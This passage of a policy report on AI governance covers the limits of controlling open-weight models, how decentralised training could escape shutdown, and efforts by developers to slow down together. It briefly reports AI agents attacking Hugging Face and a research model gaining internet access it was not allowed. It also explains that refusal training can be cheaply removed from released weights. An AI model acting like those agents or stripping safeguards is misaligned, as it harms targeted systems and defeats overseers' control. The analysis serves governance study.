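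No single provider could end this use. More than a dozen companies that rent out computing or run models for customers signed the July letter, including Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks AI. If one refused to run a model, customers could switch to another, as OpenClaw users could when Anthropic changed its terms. A government could order all providers in its territory to stop, but the order would not cover foreign providers or companies with their own chips. A smaller model is even harder to control this way because it may run on a laptop.

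Moving users to a safer version is the least coercive option. A developer can publish a better model, and the makers of popular programs can make it the default. Runway instead removed its model's page, leaving an error message, and visitors learned from other users where to get the old model. A page that explained the problem and linked to a safer replacement would probably have persuaded more of them to switch, but not those who wanted the old model for outputs the safer one wouldn't produce.

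### Licences

A licence gives a developer some legal power over copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids a list of harmful uses. The licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely and calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developer had no technical means of restricting copies on users' computers, and could not sue people it could not identify.

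Other models come with hardly any conditions. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes the weights of GLM 5.2, by the Chinese developer Zhipu, as MIT-licensed. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the licence notice. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms can influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they are unlikely to deter criminals.

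### Can safeguards survive further training?

Since developers cannot correct a model after release, some try to make it safer beforehand. The usual method is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous information remains in the model, and anyone who has the weights can undo the training. The House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

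A different approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 2,500 books' worth of text.

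The filtered models resisted better than those with other safeguards in all but one comparison. After further training on harmless Wikipedia articles, they still did as badly as before on questions about the dangerous subject, while some safeguards that developers add later had weakened. Combining filtering with these later safeguards gave the strongest protection.

These results don't show that filtered models are permanently safe. The tests stopped at 300 million tokens, and a well-funded group could use more. The models were also small by current standards, and they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering still limits who can misuse a model, because replacing the missing knowledge takes data and expertise as well as the weights.

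*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current open-weight safeguards improve safety initially but leave in place harmful knowledge from the original training. This is compatible with the findings of *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered out such knowledge before that training began. Filtering therefore cannot repair a model that is already public.

Filtering training data may be less useful against hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general-purpose model, but finding security flaws takes much the same knowledge as ordinary programming. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Removing that ability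 might well make the model worse at the coding work its customers want.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report on their seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The report concludes that this use is already widespread but hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

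The best available figure for the use of open-weight models comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen to compare prices, so they may not represent the whole market. But the figure leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own computers, and the committees warn that it could greatly understate the total.

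The committees examined three companies. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved several Chinese model families. Anysphere had built the main model of its coding program, Cursor, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access over the internet.

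The committees base their warning that removal could take years largely on a comparison with telephone equipment. In 2012 another House committee called equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a threat to American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid to replace it. Lawfare reports that the approved cost grew from $1.9 billion to $4.98 billion and that the work was still unfinished after six years.

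The comparison is only partly convincing. Technicians have to visit every radio mast, while a company that uses a hosted model may be able to switch by changing a setting. The committees say that replacing AI models can take months, not years. But a company such as Anysphere, which trained its own product on top of a Chinese model, would have to repeat that training on a different one. Finding the models may take even longer, because a supplier can adapt and rename one without telling its customers where it came from. Finding and replacing them could therefore plausibly take years across a whole economy, though probably not at most individual companies.

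The report makes 12 recommendations, which would ban Chinese models from federal computer systems and work on federal contracts, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for them either, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) adds that products would need an AI bill of materials listing the models they contain. The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and government agencies as early customers.

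These measures would leave existing copies alone and try to change what large organisations use. They could work, because a federal contractor has a strong reason to comply. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor had already told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk. But purchasing rules would not have stopped the attacker who, according to press reports the committees cite, used a tool running on a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

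Uren supports the proposal for American models but calls the report's discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have hidden flaws. DoorDash, for example, already treated the models' output as untrustworthy and checked their files for tampering.

China's government may also restrict supply. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the government was considering export limits that could cover open-weight models. Such limits could stop future releases from reaching foreigners, but could not recall the weights they already have.

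### The case for openness and the replies

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Press reports suggested that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged the government not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signers, including Nvidia and, later, OpenAI.

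The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that openness is worth the risk because outside researchers can inspect a model and find its flaws, and because competition between suppliers lowers prices. It adds that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

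Anthropic's June shutdown supports that last argument. Because Anthropic controlled access to its models, it could obey the government within hours, but in doing so it cut off every customer, whatever they were using the models for. A company running an open-weight model on its own computers would have been able to keep using it.

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In Anthropic's 27 July statement, Amodei denied ever having sought a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using such models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead wanted tighter controls on chips, action against companies that copy rivals' models on an industrial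 scale by training on those models' output, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. In computer security, defenders can at least repair a flaw soon after they find it. The balance between attackers and defenders may therefore differ between dangers, which makes a single rule for all open-weight models hard to justify.

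Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signers sell chips, cloud computing or tools to people who use open ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the attack on Hugging Face undermines the case for closed models, because OpenAI's model was closed. The incident shows that keeping weights private does not prevent harm, but OpenAI was able to end the activity because the weights were private.

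The main disagreement is therefore about what should happen before release. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Anthropic wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected, but a developer cannot withdraw a published model that turns out to be harmful. This is a strong reason to test the most capable models first, even if tests cause delays and sometimes miss dangers.

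Testing would also involve far fewer parties than a withdrawal, because only a handful of developers produce the leading open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A dangerous skill would then usually appear in a closed model first, so governments may know in advance what to test for.

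Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and a single company could undo the restraint of all the others by publishing a dangerous model without testing it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic would threaten it too.

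## Can a training run spread across many owners' computers be stopped?

Testing a model before release assumes that a developer holds the weights and can withhold them if the model fails. In decentralised training, dozens of computer owners may hold the weights before training finishes. Whether anyone can stop such a run depends on what its participants still share.

### Why training usually happens in one place

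Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, chips process a batch of text and calculate how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions. A large run divides each batch among thousands of chips, which have to combine their results before the next step so that their copies of the model stay identical.

For a model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds, and receiving the combined result takes about as long. In a data centre, where links carry hundreds of gigabits per second, a whole training step can take less than a second. Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that computers uploading at 60 megabits per second would need about 5,000 years to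 train a model the size of DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights.

At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the traffic by letting each site work alone for hundreds of steps. Every site starts with the same weights θ, trains its own copy on its own share of the text, and ends with slightly different weights θᵢ. The sites then exchange only the total change. With k sites, the average change is

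Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

and the simplest way to update the shared model is

new θ = θ − αΔ

where α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is just the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous updates, which gave better results. In the example above, 500 separate exchanges would take about 22 hours of sending, while one exchange after 500 steps takes 160 seconds.

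In a test with a model of 150 million weights, eight sites that exchanged updates every 500 steps did slightly better than a conventional run with the same compute and data. Larger runs are less efficient, however. Epoch AI cites later research in which going from one site to eight had an effect similar to losing a third of the compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as one data centre.

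Compression saves even more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and holds the rest back for later rounds. Each change takes 14 bits, including its position. For 10 billion weights, that comes to about 273 megabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection can send in about 2 seconds.

All these methods require each site to hold the whole model, which few privately owned computers can do. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead split a model into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage, and intermediate results, compressed about a hundredfold, passed between stages over the internet.

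### The largest runs so far

Several start-ups have used these methods to train fairly large models. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research trained Consilience, which the company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the largest run of its kind at the time. Covenant AI followed with Covenant-72B, and Pluralis Research with Pluralis-8B. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for every token of text.

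| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites at once, all approved | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in total | 5 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented chips in five data centres | 7 × 10²⁰ |
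| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines | 3 × 10²² |

Orion-100B has the most weights but used by far the least compute. Cruz describes it in *Orion-100B* as a two-day test of whether the method would work at that scale, not yet open to outsiders. 0G Labs (2026) claims the size record for a 107-billion-weight model that it trained with technology developed with China Mobile in 2025. The number of weights alone is a poor measure of how far training progressed.

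In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, a model trained this way and released in March 2026, did about as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. Clark (2026) thought people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 (*ImportAI 449*).

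Epoch AI also found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for leading models. At those rates, the roughly 1,000-fold gap between them would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. The runs in the table have not kept up that pace. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, a network of volunteers whose computers simulated proteins for medical research, was the largest project of its kind. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could train a leading model. But miners bought that equipment because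 it earned them money, so a training network of that size would probably have to pay its members well.

### One company or many owners

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training run that use these methods. They call a run "distributed" when one company coordinates several data centres, and "decentralised" when a community provides the computers and there is no central coordinator. Only decentralised training threatens the ability to shut a run down, since a company can stop its own run wherever the chips are.

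Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* belongs to the first kind. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a run divided into groups of chips that carry on when other groups fail. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a run in eight groups made progress 99% of the time, compared with 42% for an undivided run. But the run still has a single point of control, because a central synchroniser, which Google controls, merges the groups' updates. Stopping the synchroniser would halt the merging. If the synchroniser needs updates from at least K of M groups, stopping M − K + 1 groups would also halt it.

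Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised. The two largest open runs of 2026 still depended on their organisers in several ways.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Covenant AI developed it | Pluralis developed it and checked newcomers' copies |
| Membership | Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could submit work | A Pluralis server admitted each machine |
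| Text | Covenant AI prepared it, and each participant had an assigned share | A public collection of web pages |
| Merging | A validator program chose whose updates counted | Only Pluralis's machines averaged the weights |
| Saved copies | Each participant held the whole model | Pluralis's machines saved every stage to cloud storage |

Avraham and colleagues write that their run "was not decentralized". If Pluralis had closed its admission server, nobody new could have joined, and with 607 departures in 40 days, the run would probably have shrunk quickly. If it had withdrawn its averaging machines, the copies of each stage would have drifted apart. Pluralis alone could therefore have stopped the run (a minimal cut set of one), at least until somebody rebuilt its services from the published code.

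Without Pluralis's cooperation, an outsider would have found it harder to stop the run. In smaller tests, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, but it recovered once the system dropped the missing ones. Removing a fifth of the machines might therefore cause only a temporary setback. It would be more effective to remove every machine that held the same one of the seven stages, because the remaining machines could not complete a training step without that stage.

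That would not have worked against Covenant-72B, because every participant had the whole model and could have continued training it alone if the validator had disappeared. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, so one working alone would have needed about 17 times as long. Cutting the links between participants would have extended the run from months to years, which for most purposes is equivalent to stopping it. But Covenant AI published the model at intermediate stages of training, so another group with enough chips could have resumed from the latest published version.

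### Payments that keep a run going

Participants in the Covenant-72B training run needed a reason to contribute, since eight B200 chips cost about $50 an hour to rent. They earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI-related work. Bittensor divides this work among subnets, each with its own task and share of newly issued tokens. Anyone who can cut off a subnet's tokens may therefore be able to end a training run without access to the participants' computers.

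In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied being able to do this. He had sold some tokens tied to the subnets, which affected their payments, but said that any holder could have done the same. Covenant AI also alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the group of three people who approve upgrades to the network, and he did not respond to that claim. Even if Steeves is right, a large investor can reduce a project's funding by selling its tokens.

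Training soon resumed on Covenant AI's old subnet. Four days after Covenant announced its departure, a replacement project called Teutonic started there with an initial model of 0.9 billion weights. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* (2026) reports that the project aims to eventually train a model with a trillion weights.

Teutonic is organised as a contest. Each participant takes the current best model, trains it further in private with any data and hardware, and submits the result. If the new model is clearly better at predicting text, it replaces the current best, and its maker collects all the subnet's tokens until someone else wins. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 such challenges in 70 days, of which 203 succeeded. The resulting model has 8.6 billion weights and a higher average test score than Covenant-72B, although its makers have not said what data it was trained on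 or whether that data included the test questions. They also document no safety training.

This design needs no fast links, because contestants exchange only finished models. Each contestant trains separately, so there is no shared run to interrupt. Ending the payments would remove the main reason to compete, but anyone could still download the latest winning model and continue training it.

### Chips

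Spreading a run across many sites doesn't change how many chips it needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chip exports to remain useful. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres were built in South-East Asia to serve them.

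A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in about 20 other countries, access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit covers "linked data centers" that share work, and the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

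The rule could slow a large Chinese developer that relies on chips rented abroad, but smaller decentralised runs could escape it. Covenant-72B's training used 160 B200 chips at any one time. A B200 has a little over twice the rated performance of an H100, so these amount to roughly 360 H100s, less than half the limit. The organisers of a bigger run could rent a few hundred chips from each of several providers. The wording on linked data centres should cover this, but only if somebody notices the link. Kryś and colleagues point out that INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes and could have waited longer to disguise the pattern. They think detecting such a split would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information about their customers.

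Enforcement also faces legal uncertainty and smuggling. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, which leaves the new rule's legal basis open to doubt. The rule requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass the chips on. Some of the chips sent to South-East Asia in earlier years may have ended up in China, according to National Law Review.

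Chip controls are therefore better at limiting the size of a run than at stopping one. They would have done little to stop Pluralis-8B, whose contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards at home. But their combined compute was only about a twentieth of what went into Covenant-72B, so a run that avoids data centres is likely to stay far behind the leading models.

### Is decentralised development safer?

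Some developers argue that having no off switch is an acceptable drawback, or even part of a safer arrangement. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a position paper at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, argues that spreading the parts of the most capable models over independently owned computers would reduce the risk from them, partly because it allows new forms of governance. Its author, Alexander Long, is on the Pluralis-8B team and so has an interest in the conclusion.

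The argument is more convincing if the alternative is publishing the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but a contributor who holds only one of seven stages cannot run the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops methods for training and using a model without any participant holding all of it. The owners could then collectively refuse a dangerous use, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. In an emergency, though, this arrangement is worse than a hosted model, because one company can act within hours while many owners first have to agree. Kryś and colleagues see possible benefits in spreading power over AI more widely, but say that the people working on decentralised AI have no clear solution to the lack of an off switch.

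The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is building a decentralised AI network with SingularityNET, worries about a different weakness. Someone might copy part of the network, remove its benevolent goals and run the copy for their own purposes. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes to prevent this by protecting the component that decides which reasoning step to take next. The network would split this component into encrypted shares held by many computers. These computers would work out each step together and reveal only the result, so none of them would hold a complete version that could be stolen. The rest of the reasoning would run unencrypted to save computation.

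Goertzel acknowledges gaps in this plan, which is still at an early stage. An attacker could collect enough of the network's answers to train an imitation. Someone who registered many fake members could gain enough shares to control the network, and the protection would be weak while the network was new. The plan also would not stop a group of legitimate members from using the network to do harm.

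The plan may also make the network easier to stop, although Goertzel presents it only as a defence against copying. Requiring more shares to decide the next step makes the network both harder to copy and easier to halt. If any 67 of 100 shares are enough, a thief would need 67 of them, and 34 refusals would halt the network. If any 10 were enough, a thief would need only 10, and halting the network would take 91 refusals.

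The holders would still have to want to stop, and they might be earning tokens by continuing. They would also have to stop at about the same time, because Goertzel's design lets the network issue new shares. If the holders left one by one, the remaining members could replace them before the number fell below 67.

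## Can rival AI developers slow down together with no one in charge?

The members of a shared network can halt it if enough of them refuse to take part at the same time. Rival AI developers share no such network, so each can keep training models while the others wait, and may win customers by doing so. Whether a developer should agree to slow down depends on what it expects its rivals to do and how much it would gain by racing ahead of them.

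### Two games

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below combine everything a developer cares about, such as profit and safety, and higher numbers are better.

| What the developer and its rival do | Payoff in the assurance game | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
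| The developer pauses, the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| The developer races, the rival pauses | 3 | 5 |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will pause. In the assurance game, pausing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better if p is more than two thirds, so a developer will pause if it trusts its rival enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the other developer pauses, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from pausing. Each developer races even if it is certain that the other will pause, so trust doesn't help, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other pauses can help, because it would cut the payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. If monitors caught only half of the breaches,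 the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same expected effect.

Repeating the game can have a similar effect. Suppose the developers choose again every few months, and both race forever once either breaks the pause. A developer that cheats then gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 points in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, pausing is worthwhile when δ is at least a third. But repetition doesn't deter cheating if nobody notices it, or if one round of racing gives a developer an unbeatable lead. Developers fear such a lead from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors.

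Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which may be true of only some developers. A pause that binds everyone keeps the leading developer in front, while a company in third place loses its chance to catch up. If the leader prefers to pause as long as its rival does (an assurance game), but the rival prefers to race whatever the leader does (a prisoner's dilemma), the rival will race, and the leader, expecting this, will race too.

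### From two developers to six

A joint pause is more fragile when more developers have to comply. If six agree to pause and each is 95% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all six comply is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To raise that chance to 95%, each would have to be about 99% likely to comply.

Suppose also that one developer racing is enough to spoil the pause for everyone. In the assurance game, each developer then needs to be two-thirds sure that all five of its rivals will pause. If the rivals decide independently, that means being about 92% sure of each one, or about 96% with nine rivals. Real developers don't decide independently, so one company's decision to pause or race may lead others to do the same.

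In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to do something that would benefit all their members. Each member gets the benefit whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Olson expected small groups to do better, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice when someone shirks. The small number of leading AI developers should therefore help them reach an agreement, but it also makes each one's participation more important.

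The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) found that the arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. On the canals around Valencia in Spain, farmers took water in turn, so the next farmer in line was already there to watch the one before. A small first penalty let members stay in the group after a lapse or a false accusation.

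AI developers cannot watch one another as easily as villagers who share water, because an inspector from a rival would see trade secrets. Graduated penalties, which start small and rise with repeated violations, may also suit developers less well. A village can survive many small thefts of water, but one serious breach by an AI developer might do harm that no later penalty could repair.

### An offer, a letter and an essay

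On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a report warning that AI models might soon build their successors with little human involvement. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, the company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if systems for verifying a slowdown existed and other leading developers verifiably did the same.

That condition protects a developer from pausing alone. But if every developer makes the same offer, each can wait indefinitely for the others. Treaties often solve this by taking effect only when enough parties have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. Anthropic's offer depended instead on verification systems that did not exist, so it did not require the company to slow down at the time.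 Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier.

After the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter dated 28 July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

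OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but support among their employees was uneven. Figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the 28th, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Employees of Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, were notably absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter played down the risk of AI destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording as necessary to get so many signatures.

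Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build new ones, and that a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to study how models go wrong.

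The essay proposed three steps. Holland & Knight, a law firm, describes the kinds of limits that developers might agree on in the second step. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the four levels of global agreement that make up the third, from most to least feasible.

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embedded evaluators | Each developer, separately | Give outside evaluators the access of an employee |
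| 2. Democratic coordination | Developers in democracies, with government help | Set common safety standards; require proof of safety when a model reaches a set capability; possibly limit training compute, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI |
| 3. Global coordination | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian states, chiefly China | Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons |
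| | | Test models for dangerous abilities before release |
| | | Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself |
| | | Substantially limit the overall pace of development |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which needed nobody else's consent.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

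The four men had different ideas of what slowing down meant. Altman said progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would not have prevented the July attack, since most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. All four had agreed on a direction, but none had accepted a limit that a rival could hold him to.

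### The antitrust suit

Even this loose agreement led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions worth less. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs objected to the companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company doing so on its own.

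Ostrom found that self-governing groups last longer when the state lets them make their own rules. American antitrust law may not let AI developers do that. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the motive, including agreements simply to produce less. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A good motive is not enough to justify an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Holland & Knight thinks a court would be much more favorable to companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables than to companies that agree to slow down.

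Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts opposed an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance from the competition authorities would help. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that kept out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

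Embedded evaluators avoid part of this problem because each company can admit them without consulting its rivals. If the evaluators publish what they find, the other companies can learn that a competitor has slowed down. This raises p in the assurance game without a contract. But it doesn't remove the legal risk, because the plaintiffs base their case partly on public statements the executives made on the same day.

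### The accord and the Paris Call

Most of the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The accord calls for each company to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signers as President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

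Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The text names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord makes each company responsible for its own technology and doesn't ask any of them to slow down. These terms make it easier to reconcile with antitrust law and Trump's aims, but they also mean a company could comply fully while still racing.

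The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that it was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

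Google and Meta had therefore accepted the American accord but not the French text, and China had accepted neither. Any limit on the overall pace of development would need all of them to take part, or a way to work without them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let each government warn the other but would not slow either down.

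### Who slowed down

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026, mainly because of its own accidents. Altman said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Holland & Knight says that OpenAI also slowed its wider development after the attack and suspended work on its next Astra model.

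OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

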